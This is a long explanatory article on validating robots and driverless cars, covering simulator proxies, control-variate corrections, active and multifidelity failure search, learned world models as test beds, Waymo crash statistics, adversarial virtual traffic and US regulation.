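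They checked the predictions with more than 500 real trials of two imitation-trained policies under 12 changed conditions. The predicted success rates were off by an average of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. That is accurate enough to identify a severe weakness, such as a change in table height that cut one policy's success rate from about 65% to 10%. (Table height mattered least in Liao and colleagues' tests, but the new height they tested was between two heights used in training.) The predictions are far too imprecise to distinguish a failure rate of one in 100 from one in 100,000. The method also needs access to the policy's internals, and editing a starting image cannot reveal a worn joint or a slippery floor.

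## Using simulators and other cheap stand-ins

Testers can rarely collect enough failures from a physical robot to train a predictor, so they often use a proxy, which is a system that is easier to test than the target, the system whose failures matter. The proxy is usually a simulator, but it can also be a less detailed simulation, an earlier version of the policy or a neural network that generates the robot's camera images. If the proxy fails in the same scenarios as the target, thousands of proxy runs could satisfy the fourth premise, that testers can collect enough data.

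### False alarms and hidden failures

Suppose a robot arm would fail in 100 of 10,000 scenarios, and a tester runs all 10,000 in a simulator.

| | Arm fails | Arm passes |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator predicts failure | 60 | 240 |
| Simulator predicts a pass | 40 | 9,660 |

The 240 false alarms are failures that exist only in the simulator. They make the arm look three times as unreliable as it is, but they do little harm to a search for failures. One in five of the flagged scenarios is a real failure, compared with one in 100 scenarios overall, and each false alarm wastes only one trial on the arm.

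The 40 hidden failures are a bigger problem, because a tester who runs only the flagged scenarios will never see them. Finding them means trying scenarios that the simulator passed, and only one in 243 of those fails. Finding a hidden failure this way takes more than twice as many trials on the arm as finding a failure of any kind by random testing. Improving the simulator would make the remaining hidden failures rarer and so harder to find.

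A simulator can also be good at revealing one kind of failure but bad at another. Self-driving car testers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) said that a simulator good enough for testing how a car plans its path may be unsuitable for testing how it perceives the road. Lighting, shadows and sensor behaviour are especially hard to reproduce.

### Correcting a simulator's average

A tester who wants the average failure rate can correct a biased simulator with a few paired trials, which run the same scenario on both systems. The standard technique is called control variates. Let F be the result on the target and G the result on the proxy. The tester draws n scenarios from P_X for paired trials and another k for the proxy alone, and calculates

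estimate = (1/n) × Σ (F_i − βG_i) + (1/k) × Σ βG′_j,

where G′ is a result from the extra proxy runs and β sets how strongly to rely on the proxy.

Suppose the arm fails five of 20 paired trials, or 25%. The simulator fails 40% of the same 20 scenarios but only 30% of 2,000 others, which suggests that the 20 were unusually hard. With β at 0.5, the estimated failure rate is 0.25 − 0.5 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 0.30 = 0.20. A simulator that is too pessimistic by the same amount everywhere does not bias the estimate, because its error appears in both proxy averages and cancels.

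The two sets of scenarios are independent, so the variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × [Var(F) − 2β Cov(F, G) + β² Var(G)] + (1/k) × β² Var(G).

Setting the derivative with respect to β to zero gives the best value,

β = [k/(n + k)] × Cov(F, G)/Var(G).

Putting this back into the formula, and writing ρ for the correlation between F and G, gives

variance = [Var(F)/n] × [1 − (k/(n + k)) × ρ²].

The first factor is the variance from the n target trials alone, and the second is the reduction from using the proxy. For 20 paired trials and 2,000 extra proxy runs, the reductions are as follows.

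| Correlation | Reduction in variance | Target trials needed for the same precision without a proxy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 2% | 20.5 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 27 |
| 0.9 | 80% | 101 |

Running the simulator more often barely helps here. At a correlation of 0.5, even unlimited runs would reduce the variance by only 25%.

The simulated arm in the earlier table makes the search for a failure 20 times faster, but it hardly improves the estimate of how often failures occur. Its correlation with the real arm is 0.34, so using it would cut the variance of that estimate by about 11%.

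*Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) derives the variance formula and applies it to real driving. The simulator reconstructs recorded drives, so each paired event has a real and a simulated version. The real and simulated values for the closest distance to another vehicle at intersections had a correlation of 0.995. Combining 138 real events with 781 extra simulated ones gave the same precision as 807 real events alone. However, the simulator was replaying drives that the same policy had already completed, and such close agreement is less likely in a dangerous scenario that no car has driven.

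The simulator was far less useful for a physical quadruped that had learned to walk by reinforcement learning. The robot's error in following speed commands had a correlation of only 0.07 with its error in simulation, and 400 extra simulator runs reduced the variance by 0.3%. Luo and colleagues then trained a small network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the speed command. The correlation rose to 0.62, but training used 50 of the 200 real trials, and the final variance was only about 6% lower than without a simulator. They equate this gain with 38% more real trials, which appears to leave out the 50 used for training. By their formula, 145 paired trials would match 200 ordinary ones, so adding the 50 training trials leaves a saving of about five.

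### When there are too few paired trials

The tester has to estimate β and the margin of error from the same few paired trials, and the margin can come out too small. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by adding the average difference between real and simulated results to the simulator's overall average, which amounts to fixing β close to 1. It then calculates confidence intervals that are valid for any number of trials. But a poor simulator can make the estimate worse. If real and simulated scores vary by the same amount, a β of 1 helps only when their correlation is above 0.5.

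They tested a real robot arm on about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and rebuilt each object in the simulator from a single photograph. Each evaluation used 60 paired trials. For a policy trained to pick up a tomato, the correlation between real and simulated results was 0.72, and the simulator saved about a quarter of the real trials. The variance formula suggests that it could have saved nearly half, so guaranteed intervals require more real trials than the formula implies.

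For a more general policy, tested from four starting positions, the correlation was 0.59, and using the simulator saved about a fifth of the trials. When the researchers left out the hardest position, the correlation fell to −0.05 and the savings disappeared. The simulator apparently reproduced the difference between hard and easy positions but didn't predict which objects the arm would drop from an easy one. A correlation measured on one set of scenarios therefore may not hold for another.

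Rare failures cause a more basic problem, because the paired trials may not include any. If the arm fails one trial in 100, 20 paired trials have an 82% chance of including no failure. The measured covariance is then zero, so the program sets β to zero and estimates a failure rate of zero, whatever happened in the simulator. Measuring how well a proxy predicts rare failures requires examples of those failures on the target, which the tester lacked to begin with. Luo and colleagues limit their claims to average performance and leave the measurement of rare, severe outcomes to future work.

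### Choosing between cheap and expensive runs

Both of these methods draw scenarios at random. *Rate-Informed Discovery via Bayesian Adaptive Multifidelity Sampling* (Sinha, Nikdel and colleagues, 2024), from the self-driving company Waymo, presents BAMS, which chooses each scenario and whether to run it at low or high fidelity.

BAMS uses a Gaussian process and treats a cheap result as the full-cost result plus an error:

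cheap(x) = full(x) + error(x).

BAMS models the error with a separate Gaussian process, so if low-fidelity runs are too optimistic at one junction, BAMS predicts that they will be too optimistic at similar junctions. The surrogate gives each scenario a chance of failure q, and q × (1 − q) measures the surrogate's uncertainty. BAMS then picks the run that should remove the most uncertainty across all scenarios per unit of resources used, a trade-off much like the one Anwar and colleagues make.

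Sinha and colleagues used 44,911 recorded driving segments, each with 32 simulated continuations. They scored each segment by how close it came to a collision and counted the worst 1% as failures. A full run used all 32 continuations, and a reduced run used five. After using the equivalent of 50 full runs to train the surrogate, they drew about 2,245 segments, favouring those with a high predicted chance of failure. The table compares BAMS with simpler versions. Relative variance is the variance of the estimated failure rate divided by the square of the true rate.

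| Training runs | Share of all failures found | Relative variance |
|---|---|---|
| Random segments, full-cost only | 37% | 0.057 |
| Chosen segments, full-cost only | 39% | 0.010 |
| Random segments, cheap and full-cost | 46% | 0.014 |
| Chosen segments, cheap and full-cost (BAMS) | 51% | 0.009 |

Random testing without a surrogate found 5% of the failures, so most of the improvement in finding failures came from simply using a surrogate. Adding low-fidelity runs helped find more additional failures than active selection did. For the risk estimate, active selection mattered more, and once the segments were well chosen, adding low-fidelity runs made no clear difference.

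The paper reports that BAMS has a variance 15 times lower than random testing, but its random baseline gives the segments random scores and weights, which adds noise. Drawing 2,245 segments uniformly at random should give a relative variance of (1 − p)/(np), or about 0.044, which is five times that of BAMS.

An estimate from five simulator continuations differs from an estimate from 32 only by chance. Running more continuations removes that difference, but it does not correct the error of a simulator with the wrong friction. BAMS could in principle learn that kind of error too, but this experiment did not test it.

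### Using a proxy to choose target trials

Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, use a proxy to search for varied failures of the target. Each round has four steps:

1. Train a surrogate on the target results so far.
2. Keep the candidate scenarios that score highest on a diversity term.
3. Of these, keep the ones whose failure score reaches a chosen threshold.
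4. Divide the survivors into clusters and run the scenario nearest the centre of each cluster on the target.

The failure score applies control variates to a small neighbourhood of scenarios around the candidate x:

score(x) = (1/n) × Σ (ŷ_i − βs_i) + (1/k) × Σ βs_j,

where s is a proxy result and ŷ is the surrogate's prediction of the target result. Suppose the surrogate predicts an average severity of 0.6 for five nearby scenarios. The proxy averages 0.5 on the same five but 0.7 on 50 others in the neighbourhood. With β at 0.5, the score is 0.6 + 0.5 × (0.7 − 0.5) = 0.7.

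Ordinary control variates use real trials to correct the proxy, but here the surrogate's predictions replace those trials. If the surrogate is wrong about a neighbourhood, the proxy cannot correct it. The paper's proof shows that β changes the score's variance but not its expected value, so with enough samples the score would settle on the surrogate's local average, whatever the proxy results were. Parashar and colleagues argue that the proxy also supplies information missing from the scenario description, but it is unclear from the formula how that information would reach the score.

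The diversity term measures how much a scenario would reveal about the boundary of the region already tested. The program groups the tested scenarios into clusters. Let Z be the cluster that a candidate belongs to, or "new" if it belongs to none, and let R record whether testing it would open up new territory. The term is

I(Z; R) = H(Z) − H(Z | R),

where H is again uncertainty in bits. A candidate's weight for a cluster is w = exp(−d²/(2l²)), where d is its distance from the cluster's centre and l is the cluster's typical radius. The chance that the candidate is new is 1/(1 + Σw).

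The term I(Z; R) favours scenarios at the edge of the explored region and gives the remotest ones little weight, although the paper describes it as favouring scenarios far from those already tested. It can never exceed H(Z), which falls once a candidate is almost certainly new. With a single cluster, a candidate two radii from the centre has an 88% chance of being new, which limits the term to 0.53 bits. The limit drops to 0.09 bits at three radii and 0.004 at four. Giving remote scenarios so little weight may keep the tests realistic, but it could also leave a distant group of failures untested for a long time.

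### One physical robot and three other targets

The researchers tried the method on four tasks. For three of them, they ran the following tests.

| | Driving (nuPlan) | Robot arm (SIMPLER) | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy | Simulation in which other road users follow fixed paths | Simulator | Simulator |
| Target | Simulation in which they react to the car | Simulator with different visual settings | Physical robot |
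| Numbers describing a scenario | 384 | 19 | 3 |
| Target tests, random + chosen | 20 + 150 | 10 + 60 | 10 + 20 |
| Repeats with different random seeds | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The fourth task tested perception instead of a policy's actions. Its target was KITTI, a set of recorded images from real roads, and the proxy was a synthetic copy of the same scenes.

The paper reports that its method finds up to twice as many failures as the baselines. On nuPlan, about 32% of the method's tests were failures, compared with roughly 27% for BAMS and 21% to 23% for random testing. On the quadruped, 60% of its tests were failures and 20% were severe failures, compared with 50% and none for BAMS. The quadruped comparison is weak because it used only 20 chosen trials and two repeats.

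The quadruped is the only physical target, and it is a poor test of a simulator. The simulated robot used a policy trained by reinforcement learning and the real one used the manufacturer's controller, so any disagreement could come from the controllers as well as the physics. Many of the failures also happened because a high-speed command took the robot up to the cardboard boxes around the test area, where its obstacle avoidance stopped it. No controller could have followed those commands without crossing the boundary, so these were probably not valid tests.

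On nuPlan, the correlation between the proxy and the surrogate was about 0.15 in the regions where the car failed. By the variance formula, such a weak proxy should be almost useless. The method found slightly more failures without it (35% against 32%), although they were a little less varied.

The correlation on KITTI was about 0.5, and the proxy made a clear difference there. Coverage in this table is the average squared distance between the failures found.

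| Version tested on KITTI | Moderate or severe failures | Severe failures | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 24% | 3% | 0.78 |
| No proxy | 17% | 1% | 0.72 |
| No proxy, more surrogate predictions | 14% | 2% | 0.79 |
| No diversity term | 30% | 2% | 0.60 |
| No diversity term or clustering | 32% | 1% | 0.48 |
| Diversity term only | 11% | 2% | 0.91 |

Without the diversity term, the search found more failures in total than the full method, so a tester who only cares about the total can leave it out. The full method found the most severe failures, but its lead of one or two percentage points is only weak evidence that it is better at finding them.

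Parashar and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs a scenario encoding in which distance is meaningful. The neighbourhoods, the clusters and the diversity term all depend on these distances. If the encoding places a dangerous scene close to a harmless one, the failure score averages the two. Coverage uses the same distances, so a method that spreads its tests out in the encoding will tend to score well even if an engineer would consider the failures very similar. As with other measures of similarity, choosing a good encoding may require knowledge of the application.

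### Learned world models as test environments

Building a simulator for every new robot takes a lot of work. DreamTest avoids some of this work by learning a world model from the policy's training log. Larger world models learn from recordings of many robots and generate the video that a policy would see after each action. The policy acts on the generated video, and a person or another model judges whether the policy succeeded.

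World models can rank policies very accurately. In *RoboWorld* (2026), policy scores from 4,186 imagined rollouts had a correlation of 0.989 with a leaderboard of real trials. But each score is an average over many scenarios. A world model could predict every policy's success rate correctly and still place the failures in the wrong scenarios, which would make it no help in choosing the next test.

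*WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) checked whether policies fail in the same way inside world models as in a reference environment. The main reference was a conventional simulator of a two-armed robot. For each of 20 tasks, it compared five policies in seven world models. The best model's success rates had an average correlation of 0.60 with the reference, and none of the others reached 0.3. A second run of the reference simulator had a correlation of 0.94 with the first.

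The models were even worse at showing where in a task each policy fails. The correlations ranged from −0.12 to 0.10, compared with 0.90 for the repeated simulator. When one policy sorted blocks by size, it failed at grasping the small block in 66% of runs and at placing it in 16%. In one world model, these figures were 6% and 46%, so an engineer relying on it would try to fix the wrong skill.

Active testing depends most on how the chance of failure changes from one scenario to the next. Zhang and colleagues found 60 pairs of similar scenarios where a small change in an object's position, angle or size sharply altered the success rate. Of the 420 predictions from the seven models, 95% understated the change. In one case, turning a bottle by another 20 degrees cut the real success rate from 100% to zero. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change, and the other two predicted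 a fall of only 20 percentage points. (The researchers selected the pairs for their large changes, which leaves more room to understate than to overstate, so the 95% would not apply to ordinary scenarios.)

World models may miss failures because their training data consist mostly of successes. In *World Models Dream of Success*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026) altered the actions in successful demonstrations, for example by loosening the grip or releasing an object early, and ran them to see which failed. On one group of simulated tasks, a world model given extra training on the official data predicted success for 80% of 484 confirmed failures and was no better than chance at telling failures from successes.

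Training on altered runs with known outcomes reduced the rate of hidden failures to between 30% and 43% in four separately trained models. In the model with the 30% rate, false alarms on successful runs rose from 31% to 38%. On a real arm, the number of failures that looked like successes fell from 27 out of 30 to 10 out of 30. A low rate of hidden failures can be misleading by itself. On another group of tasks, the model missed only 2.5% of failures because it predicted failure almost every time, including for 99% of the successes.

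*WEAVER, Better, Faster, Longer* (2026) found that world models without extra training on the robot in question tended to underestimate how well its policies perform, which produces false alarms. The baseline models in *DreamTrue* (2026) made the opposite mistake and showed the robot completing tasks after a failed grasp. A tester therefore has to measure both kinds of error in each world model. *Physical AI* adds that a new policy needs a new check even if the world model has not changed, because the policy may reach situations that the earlier check did not cover.

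These errors cause more trouble in a search for failures than in random testing, because the search looks for the scenarios with the worst predicted outcomes, and some of those outcomes are bad only because the model is wrong. *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) recommends checking whether a policy or a search can exploit a world model's mistakes, such as predicting contact between objects that don't touch.

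Active testing can also look for those mistakes directly. In *Where World Models Break*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) search for ordinary starting conditions where a world model's predictions differ most from what happens. Their method, BasinLens, uses a Gaussian process to explore the whole scenario space and also changes one setting at a time in the worst cases found so far. On a block-pushing task with 12,016 possible starts, it found a severe error within 64 queries in 55% of runs, compared with 41% for a standard Gaussian-process search and 11% for random search. The difference between BasinLens and the standard search could be due to chance, and simpler searches did best on four sets of Atari game tests.

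New random seeds and slightly different starts also produced large errors, which means many of these scenarios were real weak spots. A tester could give such scenarios more trials on the target and rely less on the world model there. But finding wrong predictions requires running the target. BasinLens ran each queried start eight times, so 64 queries took 512 runs, which would take more than eight hours on a robot arm at a minute per trial.

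## Driving at speed

A car is the hardest of the machines discussed so far to test without domain knowledge. A robot arm that drops one block in 100 can still be useful, but a car that causes more than about one death per 100 million miles is worse than the human drivers it replaces. Testers cannot safely repeat a dangerous event with a real car and pedestrians. They can simulate it, but a simulator error that hardly matters at 50 km/h can determine whether the car passes the test or crashes at 130 km/h.

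### How many miles would show that a car is safe?

Kalra and Paddock used the earlier formula for a clean record to calculate that it would take 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that a car is no deadlier than human drivers. The formula gives much shorter distances for less serious events. The last column assumes 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Clean miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
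|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 65 days |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 26 days |

Kalra and Paddock note that the car industry sometimes accepts 50% confidence for vehicle components, but even that standard would require 64 million miles without a death. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years of driving by the same 100 cars.

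By June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, almost exactly the distance in the first row. Waymo compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same parts of each city. The counts below are calculated from the differences and percentages it publishes.

| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected of human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
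|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |

Although there were only three serious crashes, the comparison is clear because Waymo's true rate could plausibly be between 0.002 and 0.03 per million miles, far below the human rate of 0.21.

An independent study covered fewer miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, counted 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles (*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*). That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The institute could not calculate rates for other companies because it had no mileage figures for them.

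Deaths are too rare to compare. At the current national rate, human drivers would be involved in about 2.7 deaths over Waymo's distance, so if Waymo were only as safe as they are, it would still have a record with no deaths about 7% of the time. Its cars have been involved in at least one death. In September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell, and died after another car hit them, according to *Data* (2026), a news report from Tucson. Waymo acknowledges that it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

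The human crash rate is hard to establish, as the safety researcher Koopman (2025) points out in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*. Even the choice of unit can mislead. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide with each other, the rate is one crash per 200 miles driven, but each driver has had a crash in 100 miles. Waymo counts the vehicles involved in crashes for both its own cars and human-driven ones, because comparing its per-vehicle rate with a human rate per crash would make its cars look almost twice as dangerous as they are.

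The most important limit for testing at speed is that the human figures exclude freeways, where Waymo has driven relatively few miles. Waymo paused freeway service in several cities in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites. The crash record therefore provides strong evidence about city streets but little about driving at 130 km/h.

Waymo's safety data cover a complete service, including the staff who remotely answer queries from the cars. The data do not isolate the effect of reinforcement learning or any other training method, so they are not evidence that a policy trained by reinforcement learning drives safely on its own.

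### Small errors grow with speed

A car braking as hard as its tyres allow stops in a distance of

d = v²/(2μg),

where v is its speed, μ is the friction between tyres and road, and g is 9.81 metres per second squared. Doubling the speed quadruples the distance. A delay before braking adds v × t, which grows only in proportion to speed.

| | 50 km/h | 80 km/h | 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking distance, μ = 0.8 | 12.3 m | 31.5 m | 83.1 m |
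| Braking distance, μ = 0.7 | 14.0 m | 36.0 m | 94.9 m |
| Difference | 1.8 m | 4.5 m | 11.9 m |
| Distance covered in 100 milliseconds | 1.4 m | 2.2 m | 3.6 m |

Suppose a simulator assumes a friction coefficient of 0.8, but the real road has 0.7. In simulation, a car travelling at 130 km/h brakes for a stationary truck 90 metres ahead and stops with seven metres to spare. On the road, it would hit the truck at about 30 km/h. At 50 km/h, a car that stops with seven metres to spare in simulation would need less than two metres more on the road, so it would still stop in time.

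If the truck were equally likely to be at any distance up to 200 metres, this error would give the wrong result in about 1% of scenarios at 50 km/h and 6% at 130 km/h. All the extra wrong results would be hidden failures, the more harmful kind of simulator error.

Timing errors have a similar effect. If the real car starts braking 200 milliseconds later than the simulated one, it travels another 7.2 metres at 130 km/h, just enough to reach the truck. Such delays can come from a slower computer, a sensor that updates less often than the simulator assumes, or software that needs one more image to recognise an object.

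The control variates described earlier can correct a simulator's average, but they need paired runs in which the real car sometimes fails. To do those runs safely at 130 km/h, a tester would have to replace the truck with a soft or virtual target.

### Taking simulated failures to a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested whether failures found in simulation happen again with a real car. They used a Lincoln sedan running Apollo, an open-source driving system, on a closed track in California. They built a digital copy of the track from laser scans and tens of thousands of photographs collected while driving around it.

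In the test scenario, the car turns right at a junction while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates and walks on. Three numbers describe each test: how long the pedestrian waits before starting, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate. The car fails if its centre comes within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian's. The researchers drew 1,294 tests at random, and the simulated car failed about 2% of them. They then chose seven tests and ran each several times on the track, with a dummy on a motorised platform as the pedestrian.

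| Result in simulation | Tests chosen | Track runs | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure | 2 | 8 | 5 |
| Narrow pass | 3 | 10 | 1 |
| Clear pass | 2 | 5 | 0 |

In one of the five unsafe runs in the first row, the car braked but kept inching forward while the pedestrian dummy paused, and then hit it. If simulation and track results were unrelated, a split at least this uneven between simulated failures and passes would occur less than 1% of the time. That calculation treats the 23 runs as independent, although they come from only seven tests.

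This is a large gain for finding failures. If the real car also failed in about 2% of scenarios, random testing on the track would take 50 runs on average to find one failure. Fremont and colleagues needed eight people for half a day to set up the equipment and another half day to complete about 25 runs, so 50 runs would take the whole team at least a day and a half.

The experiment provides much less evidence about how many real failures the simulator misses. If five in eight simulated failures are real, about 1.25% of all scenarios fail both in simulation and on the track. The simulator passed 98% of scenarios, so if only 1.3% of those fail on the track, it misses as many real failures as it catches. Five track runs of scenarios that clearly passed in simulation had no failures, but they cannot rule this out, since the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is 45%.

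Repeated runs of the same test also varied widely. In one narrow pass, the car came within 1.9 metres of the dummy on the first run but stayed at least 5.7 metres away on the next two. Some of this variation came from the equipment, because someone had to start the platform by hand when a countdown ended. But the car's software also behaved differently between runs. Rerunning an identical test in simulation produced different paths, even though the simulator was deterministic.

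Fremont and colleagues measured the gap between simulation and reality by re-simulating four track runs five times each, using the pedestrian's actual timing. At the worst moment, the simulated and real paths differed by roughly 5 to 11 on a measure that combines position errors in metres with timing errors in seconds. The simulated car turned more sharply, possibly because the simulator did not correctly model driving slightly uphill. The researchers conclude that their simulator was good enough to suggest track tests but not to guarantee how the real car would behave.

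All of this happened at less than 30 miles per hour (48 km/h). On a freeway, the car would travel much farther during the software's mistakes. Apollo failed to detect the pedestrian for at least a second before the collision. In one second, a car travels at most 13 metres at the track's speed limit, compared with 36 metres at 130 km/h.

### Real car, virtual traffic

A real car can fail harmlessly at high speed if it drives on an empty track among simulated traffic. Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) tested a car this way in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, using reinforcement learning to decide when the virtual drivers should do something dangerous. The trained policy was therefore part of the tester, while the car under test used conventional path-planning software.

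Most of the time, the virtual drivers sample every acceleration and lane change from a statistical model of human driving. At a critical moment, the tester picks the vehicle whose behaviour matters most and makes it carry out a dangerous manoeuvre with a probability ε set by a neural network. An importance weight corrects for this interference.

Suppose a human driver would cut in at that moment once in 10,000 times, and the tester raises the chance to one in two. If the virtual driver cuts in and the car crashes, the crash counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002 of a crash. If the virtual driver does not cut in, the run's weight roughly doubles, so a later crash in the same run counts as about two crashes. When every driver follows the human model, the weight stays the same. This avoids much of the trouble with the earlier NASA method, whose weights can grow at every step of a long run.

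The network has to learn which moments need a high ε, and ordinary reinforcement learning fails at this. In one simulated highway task, the car crashed about once in six million normal runs, so almost none of the training data contain a crash. Feng and colleagues solve the problem by deleting the moments when the other drivers' actions could not change the chance of a crash and joining up the rest. They call this dense reinforcement learning.

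It is safe to delete those moments because they contribute nothing on average. The network learns by adjusting the probability π(a) of each action a in proportion to

q(a) × ∇π(a)/π(a),

where q(a) is the expected result of the action and ∇ is the direction of change in the network's weights. Averaging over all actions multiplies each term by π(a). If q is the same for every action, the average is

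q × Σ ∇π(a) = q × ∇(Σ π(a)) = q × ∇1 = 0,

because the probabilities always add up to 1. The deleted moments therefore add only noise. In a task where the network simply tried to cause crashes, deletion removed 99.3% of the steps. If the noise is spread evenly over all steps, which is roughly true early in training, it falls by the same 99.3%. With deletion, the network learned to cause crashes. Without it, the network made no progress.

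If the network collects its own training data, it can appear to do well by avoiding the crashes that are hardest to estimate. A version trained this way underestimated the crash rate. Feng and colleagues therefore collected the data with ε fixed at 1%, so the network could not steer the tests away from difficult crashes.

### Where the factor of 100,000 comes from

The paper reports that its method is 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than testing in ordinary traffic. The table shows the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%, with 90% confidence. The figures for ordinary traffic on the two tracks were calculated because the distances are too long to drive.

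| | Ordinary traffic | Trained traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,400 |
| Real car, 4 km highway track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 |
| Real car, urban track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 |

The two largest figures come from easier tests. With the detailed model of human driving, the method would still have needed around 10,000 laps of the highway track, about 40,000 km. This was too much for a university group, so the researchers used a simpler traffic model on the tracks. The speed-up of roughly 1,000 to 2,000 is a better guide to what the method can do with realistic traffic.

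In the simulations, too, finding crashes was easier than estimating their rate. On the two-lane highway, the trained traffic made crashes about 20,000 times as common but reduced the number of tests needed to estimate the rate by a factor of only 2,100.

The track tests included real tyres, brakes and steering, which a simulator can get wrong. They left out most of the car's perception, because the car received the positions of the virtual vehicles by radio instead of detecting them. A failure like Apollo's, which did not detect the pedestrian, could not have occurred. The radio link had an average delay of 33 milliseconds, during which a car at 130 km/h travels 1.2 metres. This error is small, but it would matter in a scenario where about a metre separates a collision from a near miss.

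### A detailed model of human drivers

The method's formulas would work for any application with rare failures, and Feng and colleagues suggest medical robots and aerospace systems. But the method depends on three things that somebody has to build for driving.

The largest component is the model of human behaviour, which gives the probability, ten times a second, that each nearby vehicle will take each of 33 actions. Feng and colleagues built it from two large sets of recorded driving at the University of Michigan. They could not use the standard drivers in their traffic simulator, because its designers had made those drivers unable to crash. The tester also needs a measure of how critical each moment is and a rule for choosing which vehicle makes which dangerous manoeuvre. Both use an estimate of the tested car's chance of crashing within about a second, based on a model of how vehicles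 move.

Errors in the model of human drivers carry over to the crash estimate. Feng and colleagues call their estimate unbiased, meaning that it agrees on average with ordinary testing in the same simulated traffic. If real drivers cut in dangerously three times as often as the model predicts, the estimate for those crashes will be a third of the true rate. Running more tests will make the estimate more precise but won't correct this error. The model also covers only other vehicles and the shape of the road, so the estimate leaves out crashes caused by rain, roadworks or a pedestrian.

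The trained traffic did transfer to a second driving system without retraining. Testing that system in simulation still took the researchers about 1,000 times fewer tests than in ordinary traffic. Apparently, the same kinds of cut-in are dangerous for both systems. However, transfer between two cars on the same highway is a much smaller step than transfer between a car and a robot arm.

The commercial truck study described earlier needed no such traffic model because it changed only the truck's sensor readings in a fixed manoeuvre and did not measure the risk on the road.

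### What regulators ask for

The United States does not yet have a federal standard for how well a driverless car must drive, so it has no federal rule on how many simulated miles, if any, can replace a mile on the road. In July 2026, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, announced a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the first such standard, according to Hunton's *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework* (2026).

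NHTSA requires operators to report crashes, and Waymo's figures come from those reports. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that the Department of Transportation has also asked Congress to require safety management systems and set up national data sharing. Both proposals concern how a company manages risk and what happens on the road, not simulator results.

NHTSA has let some companies expand before any driving standard exists. In July 2026, it gave the robotaxi company Zoox the first commercial exemption for such vehicles, allowing up to 2,500 a year for two years. The exemption covers equipment rules, such as those for windscreen wipers and rear visibility. One condition lets NHTSA widen the permitted operations as the technology matures, so evidence from early operation can affect what Zoox may do next. Zoox still needs permission from individual states.

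Track tests are best established for parts of the car that can be tested separately. A rule proposed in June 2026 would keep the existing limits on stopping distance, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). For cars without a brake pedal, the distance would be measured from the moment the software sends the braking command, which is equivalent to a human pressing the pedal. This would leave out the distance the car travels before the software notices the danger. If noticing takes half a second, that distance is 18 metres at 130 km/h.

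Simulation plays a larger part in the companies' own decisions. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced each driver in turn with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. These scenarios are relevant, but a collection of human crashes will not include mistakes that only software makes.

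NHTSA documented some of those mistakes in July 2026, when it warned developers that driverless cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances, and failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. A tester that counts only collisions would record most of these runs as passes. It would also overlook the problems at freeway construction sites that led Waymo to pause its service, since none of the company's cars in Phoenix had been in a reported incident related to freeway construction. In both cases, people who knew about driving saw a failure that a general-purpose failure test would have missed.

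### What a generic tester could contribute

The most realistic use of a generic tester is to choose which tests to run on the track. Fremont and colleagues chose theirs from random simulations, and with only three settings they could find the failures by looking at a graph. An active search would be more useful with 30 settings, when a graph would no longer be enough. The search would need only the settings, their ranges and the distance to the pedestrian. People would still have to build the digital track, write the scenario and decide that 2.5 metres is too close.

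Active testing does not fit easily into a driving standard. NHTSA wants tests that are objective, practicable and repeatable, but an active tester chooses each car's tests based on that car's earlier results. Manufacturers could reasonably complain that their cars were tested differently. A regulator could instead use active testing to find difficult scenarios, then turn the best of them into fixed tests for every car. But manufacturers could tune their cars to a published list, so the regulator would have to keep searching for new scenarios.

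Active testing could also reduce the number of road miles needed to trust a car. Kalra and Paddock's calculation leaves out everything known about the car before it starts driving. A researcher who has reworked the calculation argues that this is unrealistic, because developers take many precautions first (in a reply to Koopman in the same online discussion, also titled *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*). How confident anyone can be after a period of safe driving depends heavily on how confident they were before it.

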